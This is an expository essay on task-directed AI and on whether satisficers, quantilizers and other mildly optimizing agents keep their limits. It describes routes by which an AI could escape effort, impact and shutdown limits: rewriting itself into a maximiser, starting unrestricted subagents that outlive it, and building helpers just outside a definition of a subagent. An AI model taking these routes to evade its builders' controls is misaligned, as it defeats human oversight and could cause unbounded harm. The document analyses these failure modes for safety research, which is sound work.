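# Forbidding self-improvement and unrestricted subagents in task-directed AI

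## What is a task-directed AI, and why limit what it may build?

In AI safety, a task-directed AI is an AI that takes orders of limited scope, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. For example, a person tells it to paint a car pink, and the job ends when the car is painted. A system with a small, finishable job needs less power than one with an open-ended job, so its builders can limit that power. This is harder if the system can write software, because the limits may not bind a modified version of the system, a second AI that it builds, or a helper process that it starts. Some researchers have therefore considered forbidding self-improvement and unrestricted helpers, but they disagree about whether such a ban would hold, what its drawbacks would be, and whether it would matter.

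Most of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who set it out on the wiki Arbital between about 2015 and 2017.

### Jobs that end

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-directed AI as one that carries out orders that come from people, each with a point past which more work brings no further gain. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle the wide range of problems people can. According to Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, "make as many paperclips as possible" is not such an order, because it covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time, and more effort always yields a better result.

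The contrasting design is a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals in the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which contrasts the sovereign with the "genie", an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. Yudkowsky's task-directed AI is the same thing as Bostrom's genie. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, points out that even an AI that worked in an office and never took over anything would count as a sovereign. A task-directed AI may also act alone for as long as its job lasts, but the job itself is limited.

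Arbital gives several reasons why the limited design might be easier to make safe. The system can ask its user questions before and during the work, if it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. Its job has an end and it needs only enough power to do that job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. It should also be easier to tell a machine what "cure cancer" means, including that it must not kill the patients, than to give it a complete account of what is good. Yudkowsky still considered the problem very hard, describing the step down as one from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He also advised researchers to think through the sovereign first and list everything that could go wrong, since those who begin with the limited design may dismiss problems too early. The limited design also creates a moral hazard, because people who command a powerful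 and obedient machine face temptation every time they use it, while the makers of a sovereign face it mainly during development.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued with Yudkowsky about this in the comments under the same page. He compared the genie with an agent that predicts what a person would say if asked. The genie needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision, which he thought would rapidly become impractical, especially when the human must consult other AI systems that are also waiting on human decisions. He also thought that anyone who had a safe genie could turn it into the predicting kind of agent by having it consult the human occasionally and guess the answer the rest of the time. Yudkowsky doubted that the guesses would be good enough at the most critical moments. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build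 than a cautious, limited assistant. But he also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in problems the two designs share, such as getting an AI to do anything its builders specify and keeping its traits intact when it can change itself. In that case, giving an AI small tasks would add little safety.

### Why one pink car can take unlimited effort

Suppose a system is told to paint one car pink. Its builders give it a score, called its utility, of 1 if at least one car ends up pink and 0 if none does. No plan is certain to work, so the system rates each plan by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. If a quick coat of paint succeeds with probability 0.999, that plan is worth 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999. If painting a second car in case the first fails raises the probability to 0.9999, that plan is worth 0.9999. A maximiser,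 an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score, takes the second plan for the extra 0.0009, and would switch to a third plan for an even smaller gain.

So capping the score at 1 does not make the agent stop working. Arbital's *Mild optimization* says that an agent will use up all the energy there is if every plan has a slightly better alternative that uses one more erg, a tiny unit of energy. This condition is easier to meet than it looks, because a sensible reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to anything it has observed.

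The broomstick in Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" shows the same mechanism. In Arbital's version, Mickey Mouse orders it to have a cauldron at least 90% full by one o'clock. The task is limited to one place and has a deadline and a maximum score. But the broomstick's cameras or memory may be faulty, so another bucket always raises the probability of success slightly, and the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop. When Mickey attacks it, it repairs itself and builds subagents that go on pouring. A subagent is a process that a system starts to do part of its work and that chooses its own actions.

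One remedy is to replace the maximiser with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set threshold, say 0.95. The broomstick can then fill the cauldron and stop, rather than pursue ever better and more laborious plans. But the threshold is only a minimum. Flooding the workshop also reaches 0.95, and the rule doesn't prevent the broomstick from destroying the world. Every component would also need a bound, because a single internal routine that improves memory efficiency "as far as possible" would bring back the open-ended goal.

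### Limited effort, few side effects, and stopping when told

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a list of research problems from 2016, extends the order to all the cars on Earth and stresses the word "just". The system should just paint the cars pink, without painting everything pink to be sure of covering whatever might count as a car, using white paint under pink light because white is cheaper, or running over people who stand in the way. This picture relies mainly on three limits.

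Limited effort is called mild optimization, which means doing a task well enough without searching for extreme ways to do it slightly better. For example, a system asked to paint one car paints it and doesn't keep working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

The limit on side effects is usually an impact penalty, a term subtracted from the agent's score according to how much its actions change the world or its own power. The hope is that "a big change" is easier to convey to a machine than "a bad change". The example to avoid in *Low impact* is a system that paints the cars pink using self-replicating machines that keep replicating after the last car is done. A workable measure must register every change that a human might care about, as Yudkowsky et al. put it in *Safe impact measure*, but it must not raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact. These two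 requirements are in tension. An agent could also reduce its penalty in perverse ways, such as freezing everything within reach so that nothing changes, or altering people's brains so that nobody notices the pink cars.

Stopping when told is part of being corrigible, which means not resisting correction or shutdown by the people responsible for the system. The 2016 list includes an abort button, which must also switch off any tiny machines the system was in the middle of building. Under one suggested definition, a plan is "abortable" if the system can at any time turn it fairly quickly into a low-impact plan.

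Arbital argues that each of these properties needs the others. An agent with an impact penalty but no limit on effort would work to push its impact to absolute zero, and in doing so would find any flaw in the impact measure. An agent with limited effort but no impact penalty might find an easy method that also covers the galaxy in pink cars. An agent with both limits and a small, achievable goal might paint the car and stop.

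Another, more direct approach is to keep the system weak. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky saw two obstacles. The first is that more ability and resources help with almost any goal, so the pressure to acquire them arises in many places inside a system, and the builders would have to remove it from all of them. Taylor et al. (2016) describe the same pressure: a system would seek resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". The second is that general intelligence does not come in separate parts for cars and for planes, so the builders cannot simply turn one of them down.

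### The loophole

All of these limits apply to the system's own thinking or actions, so they may not restrict what it builds. The 2016 list explicitly forbids the AI from building another AI that paints the cars pink and then fills every place it can reach with pink cars. In that case, the first AI would have done little work and touched few things itself, because it only wrote a program and stopped.

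A system can escape its limits by changing itself, building a successor, or starting a subagent. A satisficer, for example, could rewrite its own decision rule into a maximiser's. A successor is a system built to replace or outlast the one that built it. A modified version of the original counts as a successor, so changing itself and building a successor differ in degree more than in kind. A system can also hand part of the job to a subagent without changing its own rules.

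An AI could build another AI without any wish to escape. Arbital observes that a sufficiently clever person who is feeling lazy might at some point build an AI to do the work, because that is easier and takes only a bounded amount of effort. A rule that measures only the first agent's effort would allow this. The rule would also have to count the optimizing done by whatever the agent sets going, so that the agent could build only agents at least as mild as itself. It is hard to say where the counting should end. A thermostat is a very small optimizer that keeps one part of the world at a particular temperature, and a busy system might leave behind many things that fall between a thermostat and a full subagent.

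Bostrom's scheme has the same difficulty. According to *Superintelligence 15*, he held that oracles (AIs that only answer questions), genies and sovereigns could each more or less emulate the others, and that they differ as approaches to control rather than in what they can ultimately do. A genie would therefore stay limited only as long as it did not emulate a sovereign.

An AI with no access to its own code could still improve its abilities if it could build things. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* gives humans as an example. People cannot rewrite the way their brains do arithmetic, but they do not always think the way they would like to, so they made calculators in a world that had none. The improvement took place outside the brain, so it would not have broken a rule against modifying the brain.

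### What an agent would accept in a successor

Two terms describe whether a limit survives these routes. A trait is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it would accept it in a successor. It is reflectively stable, which is a stronger condition, if the agent would insist on it in every successor.

Suppose an AI scores outcomes by the number of paperclips in the world. It would decline to build a successor that pursues staples instead, because it predicts that this would lead to fewer paperclips. It would accept a faster or smarter successor that also pursues paperclips. Wanting paperclips is therefore reflectively stable under ordinary circumstances, without anyone having to add anything to the design.

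With a threshold of 0.95, the satisficer will approve a successor that is also a satisficer and expects to reach 0.96, so satisficing is reflectively consistent. But it may equally approve a maximiser that expects to reach 0.99999999, which is also above the threshold, so its restraint is not reflectively stable. Stability is no sign of safety, since the paperclip goal is stable and the satisficer's moderation, which people would want to keep, is not.

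*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) raises the question of whether reflective stability is needed in practice. Language models had advanced quickly by then and did not yet seem to show failures caused by its absence. Perhaps AI will be able to take over the remaining safety research before any such failures appear. The lack of failures so far is a fair observation, but it is weak evidence that reflective stability is unnecessary, because a model with little say over its successors has few chances to fail in this way. The paper argues for answering the question in advance because events may move very fast once AI can automate whole fields of research.

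### Running only on known methods

According to Arbital, satisficing might stay mild if every step of the system's thinking ran on fixed, known algorithms that never maximise, and if the system built nothing in its surroundings more complicated than a pocket calculator. Yudkowsky called roughly this design a known-algorithm non-self-improving agent, meaning a powerful AI that runs on methods its builders understand and does not substantially modify itself. Its advantage over other systems might come from scale, for instance from running on one of the largest computing clusters, while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on.

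The ban on self-modification varies in strictness even within the Arbital wiki. *Strategic AGI typology* describes agents that do not modify themselves and whose component algorithms people know in full. Elsewhere, Arbital allows very weak self-modification, and its page on this type of agent excludes only extensive self-modification. A system that learns while it works could therefore meet one of these definitions but not another.

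Yudkowsky thought such an agent would make several safety problems much simpler. One is reflective stability, since an agent that builds no successors cannot build ones that lack its limits. Another is ontology identification, the problem of finding what a goal refers to in the system's picture of the world. Builders who have found "car" in that picture must find it again if the system comes to represent the world as atoms, but they can expect it to stay where it is if the representations stay mostly known and mostly fixed. Limiting dangerous capabilities would also be easier, because the builders could watch abilities develop under algorithms they understand.

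Forbidding self-improvement means losing whatever ability it would have added. Nobody knew how much that was or at what stage it would come, so nobody knew whether an agent under this restriction could be the first to reach a level of capability that mattered. Arbital gives that uncertainty as one of the reasons MIRI refused to restrict its research to such designs. Christiano doubted that self-modification was a useful category, because AI tools already help people design AI.

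An agent may try to improve itself even if its designers don't intend it to. If its way of thinking is far from the way it would prefer to think, it has the same motive to build better tools for thinking that led people to make calculators. It may act on that motive with whatever materials it finds. Yudkowsky estimated that constant supervision would catch most such cases, but that some might slip through. He concluded that researchers who want only a known-algorithm agent should still study reflective stability, so that they can build one with a small gap between how it thinks and how it would choose to think.

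## Does an AI that settles for "good enough" stay that way when it can build another AI?

Capping the score doesn't limit effort, because a maximiser told to paint one car pink can always do more to make it slightly more certain that the car is pink. A satisficer, which accepts any plan that scores above a threshold such as 0.95, may stop after one pass with a spray gun. But plans in which it rewrites itself or hands the job to another AI may also clear the threshold.

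### Armstrong's argument

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined an agent that values paperclips in proportion to their number and aims for an expected total of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure it has made 10, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't try to make more, and it doesn't obsessively recount the ones it has, as a maximiser with a capped score would.

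Now let the agent edit its own code. Suppose it has found a strategy that reaches 9, perhaps a long one that involves buying wire, renting a workshop and checking the results. It could carry out the strategy as it is, or turn itself into a maximiser first. At every decision, the maximiser picks the option with the highest expected number of paperclips. The satisficer sometimes picks another option, and in those cases it expects fewer. With U for the score and E for its expected value, Armstrong's claim is:

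E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

So if the strategy reaches 9 when the satisficer uses it, it reaches at least 9 when the maximiser does, and "become a maximiser and let it do the job" is an acceptable plan. This plan may also be easier, because changing one decision rule could take much less work than running a workshop. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximisers unless very well-written rules forbid the change.

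He allowed one exception, where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. A commenter made the related point that modest demands arouse less opposition than an attempt to take over the world. This gives a weak satisficer a reason to stay modest, but that reason fades as it becomes strong enough to ignore opposition.

Instead of changing itself, the agent can start a maximiser as a subagent, which meets the threshold for the same reason. Another commenter considered this the real problem, because the satisficer gets its paperclips and stops while the helper it built to gather resources carries on unsupervised. Even a helper that follows a simple fixed rule, such as a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself, could do enormous damage, and a ban on building maximisers would not cover it.

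### Does it want to, or does it just not mind?

Armstrong's argument proves that a satisficer is indifferent between becoming a maximiser and an equally acceptable plan in which it stays as it is. Despite the post's title, the inequality doesn't show that a satisficer wants to become a maximiser, because the threshold rule doesn't rank the plans that pass. If the agent can reach 0.95 either by painting the car itself or by building a maximiser to paint it, it has no preference between the two.

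His remark about ease seems to show that a satisficer indifferent to rewriting itself would want to do so, but it assumes that the agent considers the easiest plans first and takes the first one that passes. Such an agent will rewrite itself if rewriting is easiest. A different satisficer might start with the plans that people normally use, and would probably get to the spray gun first.

In some situations a satisficer has a positive reason to become a maximiser. A commenter called BruceyB gave the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show with a target of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, because it meets her target, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. She can therefore expect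 to reach her target only if she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss. Other commenters replied that she could choose a whole strategy at the start and stick to it. She would then need no rewrite, but on this show she would behave exactly as a maximiser does.

Sally's target is hard to reach. If the builders instead set the threshold well below what the agent can easily achieve, it has no reason to become a maximiser, but it has no reason to avoid becoming one either.

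This leaves its behaviour undefined. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 may paint the car and stop, or paint the car and then write a novel. It may also start a subagent with a different aim and then paint the car. All these plans meet the threshold, so the agent's choice depends on the order in which it thinks of them and on how it breaks ties. A satisficer faces a tie whenever two plans are good enough, whereas a maximiser rarely faces an exact one. I think this is the most serious of the three problems, because the builders can't work out from the goal what the agent will do.

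The looseness may also build up over time. Earlier work had found that a perfect maximiser keeps its goals when it can modify itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows formally that if the agent's decisions are imperfect, its alignment can decay exponentially as it modifies itself, whereas inaccurate knowledge alone doesn't have this effect. A satisficer also accepts options that fall short of the best, so each successor it approves could be a little further from the original.

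### Moving the limit into the score

Some readers objected that Armstrong had built the result into his definition, because his agent values every extra paperclip and would drop its separate stopping rule if it could. They suggested putting the limit into the score itself.

An agent that caps the expected number of paperclips at 9 will accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. An agent that counts at most 9 paperclips in each possible outcome and then takes the average will reject that gamble. But this second agent still maximises its capped score, so it will work without end to make its 9 paperclips slightly more certain. Armstrong's answer was that such an agent is already a maximiser.

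Any fix also has to deal with subagents that keep working after the first agent stops. Armstrong (2015), in *The subagent problem is really hard*, pointed out that an agent limited to a certain number of computer cycles can use a few of them to create a subagent with no such limit. Even an agent that wants to switch itself off then has no motive to shut down its subagent.

### An upper limit as well as a lower one

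*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) describes an agent that accepts a plan only if its expected score falls within a range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. A maximiser would paint the car with a probability of about 0.9999, which is outside the range, so the agent rejects the plan to become one. This improves on the plain satisficer, whose rule allows it to stay as it is but doesn't require it to.

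Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers*, also from 2017, covers a wider class of agents, which maximise f(E(U)), where f is some function of the expected score E(U). If f always increases, the agent is an ordinary maximiser. If f peaks at 0.93, the agent aims for an expected score of 0.93, and a successor that overshoots does worse by the agent's own standard.

An agent that aims to keep its expected score within a range may prefer not to learn certain things, since seeing that the car is already pink would push its estimate above 0.95. A more serious flaw, which Armstrong himself identified, is that the agent can mix an extreme plan with a useless one. It could start a maximiser with probability 0.93 and otherwise do nothing, and the rule would allow this because the expected score is 0.93 × 0.9999, or about 0.93, which is within the range. The range also applies only to the car,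 so it doesn't limit a subagent that leaves the car alone and pursues something else.

### Charging for thought and time

Another approach is to penalize effort. Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) considers agents whose thinking runs on hardware in the world they act on, so their score can include a penalty for thinking.

She compared their situation to a slot machine that prints tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1. The player pays for each ticket and can cash in only the best one. If the best ticket so far is x, one more ticket improves it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. The player should stop once that is less than the price c, which happens when x is above 1 − √(2c). A higher price lowers this threshold, from 0.9 at a price of 0.005 to 0.8 at 0.02. The player is maximising throughout but behaves like a satisficer. An agent that loses points from its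 score for every plan it examines would behave similarly. It has no reason to abandon its threshold while the penalty applies, because the threshold follows from the score.

The penalty on thinking must therefore cover thinking that the agent passes to others. Kinniment thought this would be very hard to specify, because the penalty should count thinking by the agent's delegates and successors but not all future thinking by humans. If the agent finds a way to compute elsewhere without penalty, it goes back to full maximising at the next step. If the chance of this is 1% at each step, the chance that it has happened is 63% after 100 steps and over 99% after 500. Kinniment hoped that an agent still penalised for thinking would take the first adequate action it found, and would probably miss this way of avoiding the penalty if most adequate actions don't involve delegation. She didn't expect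 a simple version of this approach to work.

Builders could instead penalize time. The agent chooses a finishing time T, and its score is the value of the job's state at T minus a fixed penalty for each hour until then. If the job is worth at most 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per hour, working for more than 100 hours always gives a score below zero. Painting a second car to gain 0.0009 is worthwhile only if it takes less than about five minutes. The penalty also accumulates while a subagent works, so the agent can't avoid it by delegating.

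But a powerful helper finishes sooner, so the charge gives the agent a reason to build one. And because nothing after T affects the score, a subagent that is still painting cars the next day doesn't lower it. The builders could also reward the agent if it, its subagents and its successors are all off at T. They might define "off" by whether a person who saw the state of the world at T would agree that everything was off, but this works only if the person notices every subagent.

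### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a higher score is better. Its agent, developed in a project led by Jobst Heitzig, has a set of acceptable results called an aspiration. For example, it might have to buy ten apples and oranges in total, at no more than one euro each.

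The agent uses its model of the world to work out which totals it can reach from each situation and with each action. At each step it can choose almost any action, as long as it balances that action with another. Suppose it aims for 10 paperclips on average, and the action it chooses leads to at least 12. It finds a second action that leads to at most 8 and tosses a fair coin to choose between them, which gives ½ × 12 + ½ × 8 = 10. It carries the new target, 12 or 8 depending on the toss, into the next step. Dima and colleagues proved that this always meets an achievable target on average if the world has finitely many states, never returns to an earlier one, and matches the agent's model.

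A satisficer is the special case in which the acceptable range extends to the maximum. As the algorithm runs, the range can shrink until it no longer includes the maximum, so an agent that starts as a satisficer avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

Many actions satisfy the aspiration, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them. One criterion is the "disordering potential" of a situation, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there if it tried. Another is how far the agent departs from a default behaviour, such as one learned from watching people. Dima and colleagues advised against simply minimising these measures, because that would bring back extreme choices. They preferred that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely to be picked.

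This algorithm treats starting a subagent like any other action with a predicted result. It guarantees only the average outcome, so the agent could meet a target of ten paperclips by starting a helper that makes 10,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise makes none. A preference for low-variance actions would count against this gamble but not rule it out. The agent also ignores anything that happens after its episode ends or that its chosen measures leave out. To exclude a helper that maximises, the design would need a further rule against causing others to maximise, which Heitzig's group had left outside the scope of its work in 2024.

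### The other-izer problem

*Other-izing*, an earlier Arbital page by Yudkowsky, poses the general open problem of finding a way to choose actions that is neither maximising nor satisficing, that an agent with limited computing power can use, and that is preferably reflectively stable. No real agent can maximise, because it can't work out the expected score of every possible action. Satisficing lets an agent build a maximiser as its successor, and it can also waste a good plan. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 and a plan worth 0.98 may deliberately fail 3 times in 100, since 0.97 × 0.98 is still just above 0.95.

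Yudkowsky also considered the "meliorizer", which keeps its current policy until it finds a better one. It can approve another meliorizer as its successor, but it would approve becoming a maximiser if that raised its expected score. For a task-directed AI, he also wanted a setting for how hard the agent tries, which would have to survive self-modification too.

Limiting an agent's own effort can't ensure that it keeps settling for "good enough", because building a second AI that optimizes hard may be the low-effort way to finish the job. The same problem arises on a smaller scale inside the agent. According to Arbital, taking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one at many steps of the agent's thinking, so the agent could maximize at some of those steps without building a new AI.

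*Tackling the subagent problem* (Armstrong, 2016) sketched a way to measure how much thinking a subagent does. In its example, an agent wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, but it will be asleep when someone announces which door. It can program a robot to fetch the paperclip. A robot that opens a random door succeeds 1% of the time, and one that listens to the announcement succeeds every time, so the difference in success rates indicates how much information the robot processes. Armstrong expected this measure to fail without some further idea. He also warned that any imperfect definition of a subagent encourages the AI to build one that falls just outside it.

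A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary plans. Yudkowsky saw it as some progress because it would not be indifferent between staying a quantilizer and rewriting itself as a maximiser.

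## Does choosing at random among good plans keep effort limited?

A satisficer may hand its job to a maximiser because it treats all plans above its threshold as equally good. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that also settles for a good plan but picks it at random from ordinary plans, so it rarely picks a strange one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the design and described it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

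### How a quantilizer chooses

The builders supply a base distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability, such as the chance that a person would carry it out. They also supply a score and a fraction q. The agent ranks the plans by expected score and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these plans at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

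Suppose that people who want a pink car use a brush 60% of the time, a spray can 25%, a body shop 11%, and a body shop with an extra coat 4%, and that the expected scores rise in that order. With q at 10%, the agent picks at random from the top 10% of this distribution, which consists of the 4% for the extra coat and 6 points from the plain body shop. It therefore orders the extra coat 40% of the time and the plain job 60%. With q at 100% it would imitate people exactly, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser over the plans people might use.

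The score affects only the ranking, so among the plans the agent keeps, one that succeeds with probability 0.99999999 gets no extra weight over one that succeeds with probability 0.99. If nobody would ever use a plan, its base probability is zero and the agent never picks it, however high its score.

### Why the expected cost has a ceiling

Let p(a) be the base probability of a plan a, and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The agent drops some plans and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so P(a) is never more than p(a)/q. Now suppose each plan has a cost c(a), zero or greater, that the builders left out of the score. Adding up over all plans gives:

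Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a)

The expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent drew from the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 10% and 100 times for q = 1%. The main attraction of the design is that the builders don't need to know what the cost is, since they could include a known cost in the score.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The guarantee has to hold for every possible cost function, including one that is zero for all plans but one, so no plan a may have a probability above p(a)/q. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within that limit by giving the top-scoring plans their maximum probability until the total reaches 1.

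The guarantee limits expected harm only relative to the base distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. Ordinary actions may have enormous long-run effects, some good and some bad, that roughly cancel out on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then multiply the expected harm by 100 without multiplying the expected benefit, a weakness that MIRI acknowledged. Because q limits only how selective the agent is, the agent's plan may also be laborious if ordinary plans are.

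### Plans that start another optimizer

To apply the bound to subagents, let the cost be 1 if a plan starts an unrestricted optimizer and 0 if it doesn't. The expected cost is then the probability of starting one. If one ordinary plan in a million does so and q is 1%, that probability is at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in ten thousand. If 5% of ordinary plans do so, the bound is 0.05/0.01, or 5, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

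| Ordinary plans that start an unrestricted optimizer | Ceiling at q = 10% | Ceiling at q = 1% | Ceiling at q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 5% | 50% | none | none |

The real probability is likely to be close to the ceiling, because plans that start an unrestricted optimizer would probably do the job very well and so rank near the top. If 5% of ordinary plans start one, these plans could fill the entire top 1%, and the agent would then start an optimizer every time, as a maximizer might. A larger q doesn't solve the problem, since even an agent that only imitates the base distribution would start one 5% of the time.

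So the protection depends on how rare it is to build an agent. People rarely paint a car by writing an AI, but in software work, where starting agents is becoming routine, several per cent of plans could involve building one. The builders could remove such plans from the base distribution only if they could recognise them, and Armstrong had warned that an AI could build something just outside any imperfect definition of a subagent.

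It would also be hard to confirm that only a small share of plans start an unrestricted optimizer. To be 95% confident that the share is below one in a million, the builders would have to examine about three million randomly drawn plans and find none that do. If they can judge a plan only by carrying it out, the test itself could start such an optimizer.

### One draw or many

These figures assume that the agent draws only once for the whole job, choosing in advance a complete policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation it might meet. If the agent draws again at each step, the guarantee is much weaker, because the factor of 1/q can apply each time.

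Suppose that building an unrestricted optimizer takes three steps, and that people take each step 1% of the time, independently. The base probability of all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A single draw with q = 1% raises this to at most one in ten thousand. But if the agent makes a separate draw with q = 1% for each step, each step can become certain, so the agent can be certain to build the optimizer.

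Some harms don't build up this way. If each step does separate damage and the total is the sum, step-by-step drawing still does at most 1/q times the base amount of damage. Taylor warned against relying on this, with the example of a program that buys or sells one Google share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file. If the trades spelled out the code of a dangerous AI, no single trade would be more than twice as likely as under a coin toss, yet together they would start the AI. A program that draws each trade independently wouldn't do this, but the example shows that limiting each step doesn't by itself limit the combination.

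The builders could instead divide one allowance among the steps. To keep the overall factor at 100 over a job of 100 steps, each step can multiply probabilities by at most about 1.047, so the agent would discard only the worst 4.5% of its options each time, which is barely selective.

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a middle way in 2018, which she called quantilal policies. She used a Markov decision process, a model with a finite list of states in which the agent's action and the current state fix the probabilities of the next state. She assumed that the hidden harm consists of a penalty attached to each state. The agent compares how often it visits each state with how often the base policy would, takes the largest ratio, and maximises its expected reward minus a constant times that ratio. If "an unrestricted optimizer is running" is one of the states, visiting it 100 times as often as people do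 lowers this score a lot, however many small steps led there. Kosoy proved that a computer can find such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the model, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary maximising.

Her method requires a model that includes every harmful combination as a state. For the trading program, the states would have to record the whole million-digit file, which has 2^1,000,000 possible versions. The model also leaves out the agent's own decision rule, so her theorems don't address an agent that can rewrite it.

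### Would a quantilizer turn itself into a maximiser?

On Arbital, Yudkowsky explained why a quantilizer would be less willing than a satisficer to build a maximiser or rewrite itself as one. He imagined an adversary that can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, but can lower the expected score of the ordinary course of events only by a limited amount. The adversary can therefore do the most damage to outcomes that would ordinarily be very improbable, so an agent is less vulnerable if it spreads its choices over a range of good outcomes than if it steers towards one excellent but improbable outcome. A quantilizer behaves as if it faced this adversary, which gives it a reason to avoid creating a maximiser that would narrow down the future too far. Yudkowsky also noted a drawback: if good long-run outcomes are very improbable as things stand, the agent would try to fall short of them.

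The rule for drawing plans has no explicit aversion to becoming a maximiser or delegating to one. It ranks plans by the visible score, and "become a maximiser" ranks high. Only the plan's low base probability counts against it, so MIRI claimed only that a quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximiser if doing so is bizarre under its base distribution. A distribution taken from human behaviour would give almost no probability to "rewrite yourself so that you stop being a quantilizer", because no human is one, but it could well include "build an AI to do this".

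A general argument also suggests that random choice can't last in an agent that can edit itself. The expected score of a random mixture of plans is the average of their scores, so it can't exceed the score of the best plan in the mixture. The agent would therefore do at least as well by its own standard if it removed the randomness. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a later forum post, gives a mathematical way around this. Its agent has a set of score functions and judges each option by whichever function gives it the lowest score. The post calls this standard an infrafunction.

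Suppose two plans each look worth 1, but one is actually worth 0 and the agent doesn't know which. If it commits to either plan, its worst-case expected value is 0. If it chooses by coin toss, its worst-case expected value is ½. By this measure, randomizing is strictly better, so the agent has no reason to remove the randomness.

Taylor and Kosoy had already shown that a quantilizer is the best response to one kind of doubt, in which the agent assumes that the score it can see differs from the true score by a small amount on average over the base distribution. If that average error is at most 0.001, the score of a plan with a base probability of 10% can be wrong by at most 0.01, but the score of a plan with a base probability of one in a million can be wrong by as much as 1,000. The agent is therefore wary of rare plans and of putting all its probability on one plan. Other ways of measuring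 the error give rules between quantilizing and picking the best plan.

The post also proves that if the agent updates its infrafunction in a prescribed way as it learns, it never expects to do better by replacing the infrafunction with a different goal. This removes that reason for the agent to rewrite itself as a maximiser. The update is awkward because it depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

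A commenter argued that safety depends on the average error being small, not on the agent keeping the same goal after every observation, since an agent could keep its goal and still build a helper that doesn't share its caution. If the average error is small, even an ordinary quantilizer that draws one policy at the start is safe, because policies that build harmful optimizers would make the average error large unless they were rare under the base distribution. The difficulty is finding a base distribution for which the average error is small. The commenter expected that simple distributions wouldn't separate policies that create optimizers from those that don't, and that the ones that do would dominate the top of the ranking.

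This objection seems decisive to me, because the theorem then protects only an agent whose builders have already solved the subagent problem in another form. To fix this, the commenter suggested drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and letting the worst case become much worse outside them. The agent could then work out that a particular helper would lead to an unfamiliar situation, and reject it. But the same reasoning would give the agent a motive to stop humans from taking the world into unfamiliar situations.

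### Letting the system improve its own base distribution

Abram Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) describes a quantilizer designed to improve itself. Humans supply an initial base distribution over question-answering systems and an initial method for scoring them. The quantilizer draws some of these systems, asks one for a better base distribution and another for a better scoring method, and quantilizes again with the answers. It repeats this until another round changes nothing. Demski hopes that later systems will interpret human feedback better than the crude initial scoring method did.

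Each round can multiply the risk of catastrophe by up to 1/q. With q = 1% and a starting risk of one in a million, the ceiling is one in ten thousand after one round, one in a hundred after two, and 100% after three. Demski thought this might be avoidable if each round also made the system much better at detecting catastrophes, since the total risk across all rounds might then be negligible. He couldn't say how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

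He also worried about the random draws. A poor scoring method drawn in one round leads to a poor choice in the next, and the process may not correct the error. Many sets of values may be as coherent as the intended one, and the system could drift into any of them. By the end he suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for his project.

### Quantilizing with a language model

A language model can supply a base distribution, because it assigns a probability to every text it might write, including plans. A program could ask a model for 1,000 plans, score them, and pick one of the best ten at random. This approximates a quantilizer with q = 1% for a single decision, without further training. It takes a lot of computation when q is very small, and any tendency of the model to propose plans that start other agents carries over to the program.

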